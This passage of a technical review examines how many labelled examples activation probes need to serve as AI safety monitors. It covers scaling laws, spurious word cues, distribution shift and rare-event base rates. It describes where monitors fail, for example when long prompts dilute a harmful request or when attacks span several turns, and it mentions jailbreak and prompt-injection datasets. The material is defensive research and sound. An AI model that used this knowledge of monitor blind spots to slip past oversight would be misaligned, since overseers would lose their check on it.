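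Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the original probes rely heavily on correlated features such as background. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they used the original probe to select the false positives. In the model with two round clouds, negative examples that score highly on a probe differ from other negative examples exactly along that probe's direction. A second probe trained on them would therefore approximately recover the first, even though the model contains no background features.

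Changing the backgrounds is a more direct test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the concept, and called the resulting score *hard accuracy*. They also trained probes to mark where in the image the object was, using outlines of the objects. Chance is 50%:

| Probe | Normal accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% |
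| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The probes with the best normal accuracy lost most of their advantage over chance on the edited images. Some of this loss may be because a cut-out object on an unrelated background is an unusual input for the network. But the probes trained on outlines did better on the same images, so the activations still contained object information that the ordinary probes did not use.

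Two other measures provide a closer check of the probe's weights. The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive contributions to a probe's score that comes from the part of the image containing the object. It was 0.16 for logistic regression and 0.23 for the probes trained on outlines. *Augmentation robustness* measures how little a harmless edit, such as flipping the image, moves the activation along the probe's direction, relative to the total movement. Most probes scored above 0.95 out of 1, but this is weak evidence of alignment because a random direction in 10,000 dimensions would score about 0.99. Such a direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change.

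As the training set grew from 10 to 250 images per class, logistic regression and the probes trained on outlines became steadily more accurate, while the difference of means did well from the start but hardly improved. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that this is because an average gives little weight to exceptions. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one exception hardly changes the average, but fitting a probe can adjust its weights to classify that horse correctly. Language researchers can break such links between a concept and its surroundings more directly, by writing pairs of texts that differ only in the concept.

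### When too few examples hide a concept

A probe's failure is evidence that a concept is absent only if the same method could have detected the concept had it been present. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tests whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B received the rules of a small symbolic maze and chose between two branches. Sion then used a probe to predict how the rejected branch continued from the 5,376 activations at one layer just before the answer.

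Sion also gave the probe an easier task as a positive control: name the first state on the *chosen* branch, out of 12 candidates. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time, and Sion required 80% before interpreting a failure on the main task. The control accuracy depended heavily on the number of training mazes:

| Training mazes | Control accuracy |
|---|---|
| about 218 | 39% |
| about 421 | 62% |
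| about 852 | 75% |

After Sion collected more mazes, the probe reached 88.6% on new ones and passed. With only the smaller training sets, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the model barely represents even the start of the branch it has chosen. This probe matches the activation against a separate vector for each candidate, which is harder than a yes-or-no decision, so these figures are not a general rule for linear probes.

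The choice of layer also contributed to the early failure. Sion's first attempt at the control used layer 56 and reached only 40% accuracy, while a later check at layer 40 reached 75%. If a probe fails, researchers should therefore try other layers as well as more examples, and treat the failure as inconclusive while accuracy on the control is still rising.

After the probe passed, Sion tested it on the rejected branch again. In the condition designed to rule out clues from the candidates themselves, the probe picked the correct continuation 52.1% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. This failure is more informative than the earlier ones because the probe could read other facts about the maze. The model may still represent the rejected branch, but more faintly than the chosen one, and a fainter concept takes more examples to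 detect.

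## Learning curves measured on language models

Sion's control probe kept improving as the training set grew fourfold, but three training sizes are too few to show where accuracy would level off. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured learning curves from 32 to a million labels for two kinds of probe on 20 language models. They measure error as E = 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe. E is not an error rate; for two round Gaussian clouds, for example, an E of 0.056 corresponds to an error rate of about 13%.

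### Datasets that the words alone give away

A learning curve is only informative if the task is hard enough for extra labels to matter. Wu and Wei probed 26 public safety datasets and found that many were too easy or too small. On 14 of them, they could also test a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and pairs of neighbouring words without using a language model. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14. On seven of these, a probe on a model with 7 billion parameters reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labels.

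When certain words give away the label, a probe can seem to need few examples, because those words move the two class averages far apart and the number of examples needed falls steeply as the separation grows. The learning curve then shows how quickly the probe learns those words. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, found that a classifier using only word counts detected jailbreak prompts (texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training) with an AUROC of 0.98, and with an average of 0.84 from 25 labels. Every jailbreak prompt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 most telling words. For toxic messages, the word-count classifier fell from 0.90 to 0.71 on a test set in which toxic and harmless texts used similar words. A probe transferred from another model fell less, from 0.95 to 0.85.

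The cue can be even more trivial than a word. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature that responds mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space.

### Six datasets of minimal pairs

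To prevent such shortcuts, Wu and Wei built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label:

| Task | Shared by both examples | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Bruce Darnell served in" | "United States Army" (true) or "United States Marine Corps" (false) |
| Sycophancy | a user's question and the assistant's agreement | whether the user's claim is true |
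| Policy violation | a piece of content | the rule that it may or may not break |
| General harm | most words of a request | a few words, such as "twenty pound" notes or "stage money" notes |
| Jailbreak | a text or code that wraps the request | the harmful or harmless request inside |
| Prompt injection | an email, web page or tool output | the harmful or harmless instruction inside |

Each dataset has at least a million training examples and a separate test set of 36,000. Some cues to the label remain in the text. In the general harm pairs, which Claude wrote, "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only on the harmless side. An editing pass reduced this difference to 7,377. In the truth test set, a classifier using a single sentence could detect false given names from their spelling with an AUROC of 0.85.

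Minimal pairs are also harder to classify than most of a monitor's inputs, since ordinary harmful and harmless requests differ by far more than a few words. A probe may therefore need fewer labels for everyday traffic than the counts given below. The truth task is harder still because its test statements concern relations, such as being married to someone, that do not occur in the training set, so its curves also reflect some transfer to new kinds of input.

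### Two probes on 20 models

The *last-token probe* is a penalised logistic regression on one layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. Wu and Wei chose the layer and penalty separately for each run. The *all-layer probe* uses the design of Constitutional Classifiers++, a defence against jailbreaks. It has a weight for each activation value in every layer. It scores each token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest smoothed score. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe.

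The models are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Seven belong to the Qwen2.5 family and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The other 13 come from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 families. For each combination of model, task and probe, Wu and Wei used ten training set sizes and repeated each run three times.

### Two scaling laws

With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe on the truth task fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. If P is the number of parameters in billions, the errors follow a power law:

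E(P) = A·P^(−α), with A = 0.147 and α = 0.216.

Each doubling of the model multiplies the error by 0.86. Wu and Wei treat E(P) as the probe's floor on that model. With n labels, the error is

E(P, n) = E(P) + (0.5 − E(P)) · B / (B + n√P), with B = 3,427.

The last fraction is the share of the possible improvement that remains. It starts at 1 and drops to one half at n = B/√P, which we call the half-gain size. A model four times as large therefore needs half as many labels to achieve the same share of the improvement.

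For the 14B model, which has 14.8 billion parameters, the error floor is 0.082. With 5,000 labels, n√P is about 19,200 and the remaining share is 0.15, so the predicted error is 0.082 + 0.418 × 0.15 = 0.145. The law predicts an error of 0.10 at about 20,000 labels, and the measured curve reached that error at about 17,000.

It is not always this close. The next table compares the number of labels needed for an error of 0.15, as calculated from the law, with the number read off the measured curves:

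| Qwen2.5 model | Measured | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| 3B | 8,500 | 20,000 |
| 7B | 16,000 | 7,900 |
| 14B | 3,700 | 4,600 |
| 32B | 6,800 | 2,600 |
| 72B | 790 | 1,500 |

For most models, the number of labels the law predicts is wrong by a factor of two to three, even though the fit included all of them. The learning curves are so flat that a small mistake in the predicted error leads to a large mistake in the number of labels.

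### How well the laws fit and predict

On the truth task, every Qwen2.5 model lies within 0.012 of the first law. The second law differs from the 70 measured errors by a root mean square of 0.030 and by at most 0.115. Fitting a separate half-gain size for each model reduces the root-mean-square difference to 0.017. Wu and Wei also tried other curve shapes, and in nine of ten settings this one fitted best among those with one parameter.

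The last-token probe improves more gradually, so its law needs an extra exponent g:

remaining share = B^g / (B^g + (n√P)^g), with g = 0.61 and B = 304.

This version misses the measurements by 0.025 on average.

A fairer test is to predict the error of a model left out of the fit. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to at least three of a family's smallest models and predicted the error of the next larger model. With the largest training sets, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% within 0.05. Over whole learning curves, only 47% were within 0.02.

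Models of neighbouring sizes have similar errors, so simply guessing that the next model would have the same error as the last one came within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the first law. The first law's advantage is clearer when predicting the errors of much larger models. When fitted to the models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, it predicted the errors on the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the guess.

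The laws can also help a team decide whether to collect more labels or move to a larger model. Wu and Wei compared these options by multiplying parameters by labels, and looked at 45 cases in which one option's product was at least twice the other's. The laws correctly predicted which option had the smaller product in 33 of them. The best competing rule, which is to move to a larger model once the current curve has flattened, was right in 26. The product leaves out the price of labelling, so a team that pays annotators would need to add it.

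### The same model needs very different numbers of labels for different tasks

The floors and half-gain sizes in this table come from the fitted laws for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-7B, and the last column comes from the measured curves:

| Task | Floor | Half-gain size | Labels for an error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.023 | 41 | 920 |
| Sycophancy | 0.050 | 480 | 3,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.063 | 40 | 8,200 |
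| Policy violation | 0.093 | 870 | 220,000 |
| Truth | 0.095 | 1,240 | not reached |
| Jailbreak | 0.113 | 770 | not reached |

On the four tasks where the probe reached an error of 0.10, it needed between 920 and 220,000 labels. The half-gain size does not predict this number well. General harm and prompt injection have the same half-gain size, but prompt injection needs about nine times as many labels because its error floor is closer to 0.10.

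The half-gain size also depends on the model family. On the truth task, it would be about 140 for an 8-billion-parameter model in the Qwen3.5 family and 1,200 for one in the Qwen2.5 family. The benefit of a larger model varies between families too. When Wu and Wei replaced √P with a freely fitted power of P, the exponent for the all-layer probe was 0.51 for Qwen2.5, 0.16 for Gemma 4 and 0.11 for Ministral 3.

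Deployed assistants may need fewer labels than these base models. Wu and Wei ran the last-token probe on the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. The probe's error was lower than the base-model laws predicted in all 56 combinations of model and training size, by 0.084 on average.

### Why larger models might need fewer labels

The half-gain size falls as models grow, although the probes gain weights. These are the values for the truth task, fitted separately for each Qwen2.5 model:

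| Model | Layer width | All-layer probe | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 8,177 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 2,036 | 395 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 975 | 127 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 2,132 | 99 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 846 | 65 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 1,356 | 63 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 243 | 15 |

Width grows ninefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the all-layer probe's half-gain size falls 34-fold. The last-token probe's half-gain size falls about 120-fold, but its value for the largest model, 15 examples, is an extrapolation because the smallest training set had 32.

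Wider layers would need more labels if only the width d mattered. The worst-case theorems are still correct, because they cover the hardest possible data for each width. Under the average-case formulas, real data might behave differently for two reasons: larger models may separate true and false statements better, and the activations may have fewer effective dimensions relative to the concept. Wu and Wei measured neither quantity, so both explanations are interpretations.

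We can use the difference-of-means formula to estimate how much each might contribute. For AUROC, it becomes

E ≈ Φ(−√2 ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n)),

where d now stands for the effective number of noisy directions. With a million labels, the last-token probe has an error of about 0.26 on the smallest model and 0.06 on the largest. These errors correspond to separations of 0.9 and 2.2 standard deviations. The larger separation alone would reduce the half-gain size about tenfold. To explain the rest of the 120-fold reduction, d would have to fall from about 1,300 to about 110.

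The first of these values cannot be literally correct, because the smallest model's layer has only 896 dimensions. The calculation gives only rough estimates, because the probe uses logistic regression rather than a difference of means and the training statements are not independent. A small effective dimension in a large model is plausible, since earlier measurements found that the participation ratio did not grow with width.

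The evidence for separation is better, because training can make a concept easier to read without changing the width. Wu and Wei probed OLMo 3 7B at several points during training. With a million labels, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the finished base model. Training the base model to be an assistant then reduced the error with 1,000 labels from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16.

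Part of the improvement may come from models having learned more facts. A probe cannot detect that a statement about an obscure person is false if the model has never learned the relevant fact, so unknown facts bring the two class averages closer together. The sycophancy task uses only facts that a small Qwen2.5 model classified correctly, and on the 7B model the task's floor and half-gain size are each at most about half those of the truth task. But the two tasks also differ in format, so factual knowledge may not explain this difference.

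### The ends of the curves and the theorems

When n is large, the remaining share in the all-layer law is close to B/(n√P), so the all-layer probe's gap above the floor shrinks like 1/n. The last-token probe's gap shrinks like n^(−0.61). Ten times as many labels would therefore remove about 90% of the remaining gap for the all-layer probe but only about 75% for the last-token probe. To make 90% of its total improvement, the all-layer probe needs nine times its half-gain size, and the last-token probe needs about 37 times its own.

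On the truth task, both rates fall within the range expected from theory. The difference-of-means formula approaches its floor like 1/n. In the worst case, the guaranteed excess error falls like 1/n when a perfect probe exists and like 1/√n when none does. The theorems concern error rates, while Wu and Wei measured how well probes rank examples. For two Gaussian clouds, both measures approach their floors at the same rate, with different constants.

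For a layer of d = 8,192 numbers and an excess error of ε = 0.05, the worst-case formula d/ε² gives 3.3 million examples, but the fitted curve for the last-token probe on the 72B model comes within 0.05 of its floor after about 400 labels. The two figures use different error measures, but a gap this large still shows that activations are very different from the theorems' hardest data.

The exponent of 0.61 may describe the end of the curve imprecisely, because it also controls the beginning. The Gaussian formula starts by improving like √n and ends by closing the gap like 1/n. Compared with the last-token law, it behaves like an exponent of about 0.7 just below the half-gain size and 0.9 just above it. Using one exponent for both ends of the curve therefore explains some of the slowness, but not all. Learning may also be slow because logistic regression keeps learning which directions vary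 a lot long after it has found the difference between the class averages.

The all-layer probe does not always follow the 1/n rate either. When Wu and Wei let its exponent vary, they got 0.42 for general harm and 0.37 for prompt injection, which means the error fell more slowly than even the worst-case rate of 1/√n. This does not contradict the theorems, which bound the size of the error, not the slope of the curve over a particular range. The pairs may contain both obvious cues, which a probe learns from a few dozen labels, and subtle ones, which take many thousands.

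### Scarce and wrong labels

Most researchers train probes with a few hundred labels or fewer, at the beginning of these curves. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned features, can improve probes trained on so few labels. If a few of these features already represent the concept, a probe that uses only those should need fewer labels than one with thousands of weights.

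The study used activations from Gemma-2-9B and 113 yes-or-no datasets on topics from grammar to sport. For each dataset, it fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features whose averages differed most between the two classes. It compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks.

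A researcher who tries many probes and reports the best test score can overstate the benefit of a new method. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and then comparing the test scores of the two choices. At 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve test scores on average. The same was true when the share of positive examples varied from 5% to 95%.

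One likely reason is that choosing the features also takes labels. The SAEs had between 16,000 and a million features, so with 20 labelled examples many will differ between the classes by chance. An SAE can also lose part of the concept when it encodes the activation, and more labels would not restore what was lost.

To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then wrong too, so they compared ordinary logistic regression directly with one type of SAE probe. Logistic regression did better on average.

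A probe with very few weights can still be useful for finding mistakes in a dataset. CoLA is a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. Overall, a single SAE feature, a probe with 128 features and logistic regression were about equally accurate. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst, perhaps because a probe with fewer weights is less able to learn the annotators' mistakes.

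### When a richer probe is worth its labels

A probe that reads more of the network, or combines the numbers in more complicated ways, can have a lower floor, but it also has more to learn. On Qwen2.5-32B, the all-layer probe has 327,680 weights and the last-token probe has 5,120. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the five smaller models and predicted floors on the truth task of 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the last-token probe. They also predicted that the last-token probe would do better until about 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at about 9,100.

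The pattern is the same on the other Qwen2.5 models. With 32 labels, the last-token probe had a higher AUROC on every model, and the largest gap was 0.28, on the 72B model. The all-layer probe first scored higher at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smallest. With a million labels, it scored 0.08 higher on the smallest model but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest.

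Wu and Wei tested how well they could use the laws to choose between the two probes on 200 random combinations of model, task and training size. Using the laws led to the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases. A fixed rule of switching to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels did so in 68%.

Wu and Wei trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens from the same layer. With 100 labels, its error was 0.028 to 0.065 higher than that of a probe on the last token alone. Its error fell below the last-token probe's at about 3,200 labels on the 1.5B model, 1,000 on the 7B model and 320 on the 32B model.

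On the truth task, Wu and Wei fitted small neural networks to the same activations as the last-token probe. With a million labels, the networks' average AUROC across 13 models was 0.001 to 0.004 lower than the linear probe's. In these experiments, extra weights helped when they gave the probe access to more layers or tokens, but not when they allowed a more complicated function of the same activation.

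The simplest nonlinear extension is a quadratic probe, which also gives a weight to the square of every number and to the product of every pair. The total number of weights is

d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1,

or about 8.4 million for a layer of 4,096 numbers. The VC dimension is the same, so the worst-case number of examples grows like d² instead of d. With ε = 0.05 and a perfect probe, the 82,000 examples for a linear probe become about 168 million for a quadratic one.

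Lee and Kondor considered quadratic probes for a theoretical reason. Two models with the same outputs can use different coordinates in their last layers, but under mild conditions these coordinates differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should therefore contain an equivalent of each of its probes after any such change. They proved that, among continuous families with finitely many weights that enter linearly, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement. Quadratic probes are the next such family after linear ones.

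They then trained probes to tell singular from plural words in Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 numbers per layer:

| Probe | Weights | Balanced accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 513 | 91.9% | 38 seconds |
| Linear plus squares | 1,025 | 92.0% | 6 minutes |
| Full quadratic | 131,841 | 91.7% | 44 minutes |
| Quadratic on 64 main directions | 2,145 | 90.0% | 8 minutes |

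The full quadratic probe had 257 times as many weights as the linear one and was no more accurate. For models with 768 or 1,024 numbers per layer, fitting it exceeded the study's computing budget.

Some concepts, such as subject-verb agreement, require products of features. A subject and a verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, so knowing whether one of them is singular doesn't help tell whether they agree. Lee and Kondor gave classifiers the scores of 30 linear probes for each of the two words, or 60 scores in all. On three Pythia models, linear classifiers reached an AUROC of only 0.73 to 0.76, while full quadratic classifiers, which also use products of pairs of scores, reached 0.82 to 0.87.

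The quadratic classifiers had 1,830 features and 4,000 training pairs, or about 2.2 examples per weight. That is slightly too many examples for a classifier to fit random labels perfectly, but few enough that these classifiers overfit severely, with a training AUROC of at least 0.995, well above the test results. A more restricted quadratic, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear term, did much better. It has 184 weights for 60 inputs. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96 on new pairs, and at most 0.03 higher on the training pairs.

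A more elaborate method can also seem better because it reads every token. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. These probes beat ordinary last-token probes on about 20% of the datasets. When the comparison also included an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes won on fewer than 9%.

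## Monitors in use: new kinds of input, rare events and test-set size

The theorems on sample complexity assume that training examples and new inputs come from the same distribution. For a monitor, this assumption usually fails at launch, because developers collect or generate the training examples beforehand and don't control what users write. Later, some people try to evade the monitor, and the company updates the model whose activations the probe reads.

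More examples from the original source do not solve the problem of new kinds of input. Suppose a probe has an error rate of at most 5% on the kinds of input in its training set, but 10% of the traffic belongs to other kinds. The probe could be wrong on all of that 10%, so its overall error rate could reach 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Extra examples of the old kinds can only reduce the 0.9 × 5% term.

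A seemingly small change of input can hurt a probe's performance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe trained on MATH, a collection of competition problems, had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the same model when tested on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Describing each activation by its relation to a set of reference inputs raised the AUROC to 0.75.

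### Why more examples of one kind stop helping

We can extend the difference-of-means formula to several kinds of input, though this extension is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the class averages for kind k are μ + v_k and −(μ + v_k), where μ is shared by all kinds and v_k is specific to kind k. Each v_k has squared length V and is perpendicular to μ and to the other kinds' vectors.

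A researcher builds a probe from n examples spread evenly over K kinds. Averaging keeps μ at full length but shrinks the squared length of the kind-specific part to V/K. Sampling noise adds d/n, as before. On a kind that was not in the training set, only μ helps to separate the classes, so

error rate on a new kind ≈ Φ(−‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + V/K + d/n)).

For d = 4,096, ‖μ‖ = 2 and V = 12, this gives:

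| Kinds in training | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 16.2% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

If all the training examples are of one kind, collecting ten times as many barely reduces the error on a new kind, whereas spreading the original 1,000 examples over ten kinds halves it. Testing on held-out examples of the training kind would not reveal this problem, because a probe trained on 1,000 examples of one kind misclassifies only about 0.02% of them. The formula also assumes that the old threshold suits the new kind, which is often false.

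### Ten examples or 800 per dataset

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly, using activations from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 chat model. The probe correctly classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers, but only 54% of the answers in eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%.

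They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which belonged to three other types. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means. It generally increased with the number of training tasks and depended much less on the number of examples per dataset. Ten examples per dataset (410 in total) gave about the same accuracy as 800 (up to 32,800 in total).

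The figure of 410 understates the labelling effort, because Liu and colleagues also used 100 validation examples from each training dataset, or 4,100 more labels, to choose which parts of the network to read. Training on many datasets also did not fully make up for the lack of examples from the eight test datasets. Logistic regression reached 79% when the training set included such examples, about ten percentage points higher than without them.

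### Long prompts and a probe for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The test inputs included attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. The table shows some of the results, rounded:

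| Probe | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 14% | 63% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11% | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 36% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 29% | 1% | 1% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 9% | 26% | 3% | 1% |

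The linear probe in the first row misses almost every long attack because it averages over the whole prompt, and training it on more short examples would not change this. The long prompts had around 900,000 tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes only about 1/9,000 of the average.

Taking the highest moving average finds the harmful passage, but it causes false alarms. If each position in a harmless prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. A threshold chosen on short prompts is therefore too low for long ones.

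An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Adding long prompts to its training set solved the long-prompt problem, but training then took 22 times the resources. The last probe in the table did nearly as well without any long training prompts, because it averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A suitable probe design can sometimes replace training examples of a new kind of input, if the developers know in advance how that input will differ. The design was not enough for multi-turn attacks, a quarter of which this probe still missed.

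The comparison may be somewhat unfair to linear probes. On a separate group of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an ordinary logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. But better settings would not prevent the dilution in long prompts.

### How many examples each kind needs

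Checkervarty (2026) asked why some concepts need more examples than others. The study, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The probe scores each token linearly and takes a weighted average of the scores. The main experiments used Gemma-3-27B-IT, an assistant model with 27 billion parameters.

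The probes for each concept were trained on between 10 and 590 synthetic examples, with eight random draws at each size. Checkervarty tested them on 14 sets of conversations, each with one kind of input. The high-stakes sets, for example, included chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues and logs of an assistant using software tools.

The half-gain size, which Wu and Wei's scaling laws also use, had a median of 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. When the prompts for the synthetic data described the test conversations, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction following, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.21.

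More examples sometimes made a probe worse when the prompts defined only the concept. With conversations written by Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction probe's AUROC rose to 0.78 at 80 examples, then fell to 0.71 at 590. The probe was probably learning features of the synthetic conversations that did not carry over to the test sets.

To find out why instruction following needs more data, Checkervarty divided each training set by kind. For each test set, separate probes learned from examples of the matching kind only, from the whole mixture, and from the mixture without the matching kind. The table shows medians for synthetic data:

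| Concept | Half-gain size, matching kind only | Half-gain size, mixture | Gain kept without the matching kind | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |

The mixture figures differ from the medians of 22 and 164 because they cover fewer experiments. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested on the others.

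Each kind is about equally easy to learn, at 7 to 11 examples for half the gain. The concepts differ in how much learning one kind helps the probe recognise another. A medical record and a chatbot conversation both help the probe recognise high stakes. But learning to recognise an unjustified refusal helps much less with an answer to the wrong question, although both fail to follow the instruction. Checkervarty estimates that this difference in coverage explains 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts on synthetic data, and 66% on real data.

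The directions for different kinds were almost equally far apart for all three concepts, so cosine similarity alone would not have revealed the difference. In the model with shared and kind-specific parts, the directions for two kinds have a cosine similarity of only 0.25, but a probe trained on unlimited examples of one kind correctly classifies 84% of examples of the other.

### Estimating coverage before deployment

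The transfer AUROC, T, requires no real traffic, so a developer can measure it on synthetic data before launch. Checkervarty suggests multiplying the number of examples needed for one kind by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of kinds. If the kinds transfer perfectly, T is 1 and the multiplier is 1. If transfer is no better than chance, T is 0.5 and the multiplier is K, because only one example in K is of the relevant kind.

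For instruction following, with six kinds and T = 0.80, the multiplier is 3. The measured ratio had a median of about 6 across the test sets, so the rule would have underestimated the data needed by about half. On real conversations, the rule was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 test sets. It is therefore useful for a first estimate, but a developer should still measure a learning curve.

A probe with a half-gain size of 7 may also still perform poorly when trained on seven examples. If its AUROC starts at 0.5 and levels off at 0.95, it is only about 0.73 at the half-gain size. For instruction following, probes trained on synthetic examples of the matching kind levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.84, while probes trained on real examples approached 1. More synthetic examples of the same quality would not close this gap.

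The study has one author and covers only three concepts, so the link between coverage and sample size needs testing on other concepts. Some test sets are also small. The doctor-patient set has 86 conversations, half of them high-stakes, so an AUROC of 0.96 on it is uncertain by about ±0.04. For a third of the non-flat learning curves, the upper end of the uncertainty interval for the half-gain size is more than ten times the lower end.

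The synthetic-data experiments also used some real labels. Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking it on a development set from the same sources as the test conversations. These sets had 290 to 1,908 examples, often more than the training sets. A developer without real traffic could not build such a set and might need more synthetic examples or get a worse probe.

### Adding a few real examples

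*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used far more synthetic data for one of the same concepts. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short texts in four languages and several tones, and the researchers removed those that a simple word-count classifier could classify too easily. They trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets with 6,461 examples in total. The best probes had an average AUROC of about 0.92.

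Adding just 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to the synthetic training data raised the AUROC further. With more of these examples, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B itself when that model was prompted to judge the stakes. The synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available, so a developer who can get both kinds of data should use both.

The test may overstate how well the probes learned the concept, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. A probe can score well by reproducing how GPT-4o labels high stakes. McKenzie and colleagues checked some labels by hand and found good agreement, but also found that single words could make the probe misclassify a prompt. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency".

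The best way to generate synthetic data may depend on the concept. In *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation*, Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of the generation strategy varied greatly between behaviours. "Off-policy" data is text that the monitored model did not produce in its ordinary work. The strategy mattered most for behaviours defined by the intention behind a response, and less for those recognisable from its wording. They also concluded that closing a gap between subject areas may require much more diverse training data, which agrees with the results on truthfulness and cyberattacks.

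### When the concept is rare

Even a very accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful inputs while raising a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million inputs, 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so only 90 of about 1,090 alarms, or 8%, are correct.

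In general, if a share π of inputs is harmful, t is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

For the same probe, this share depends heavily on π:

| Harmful inputs | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

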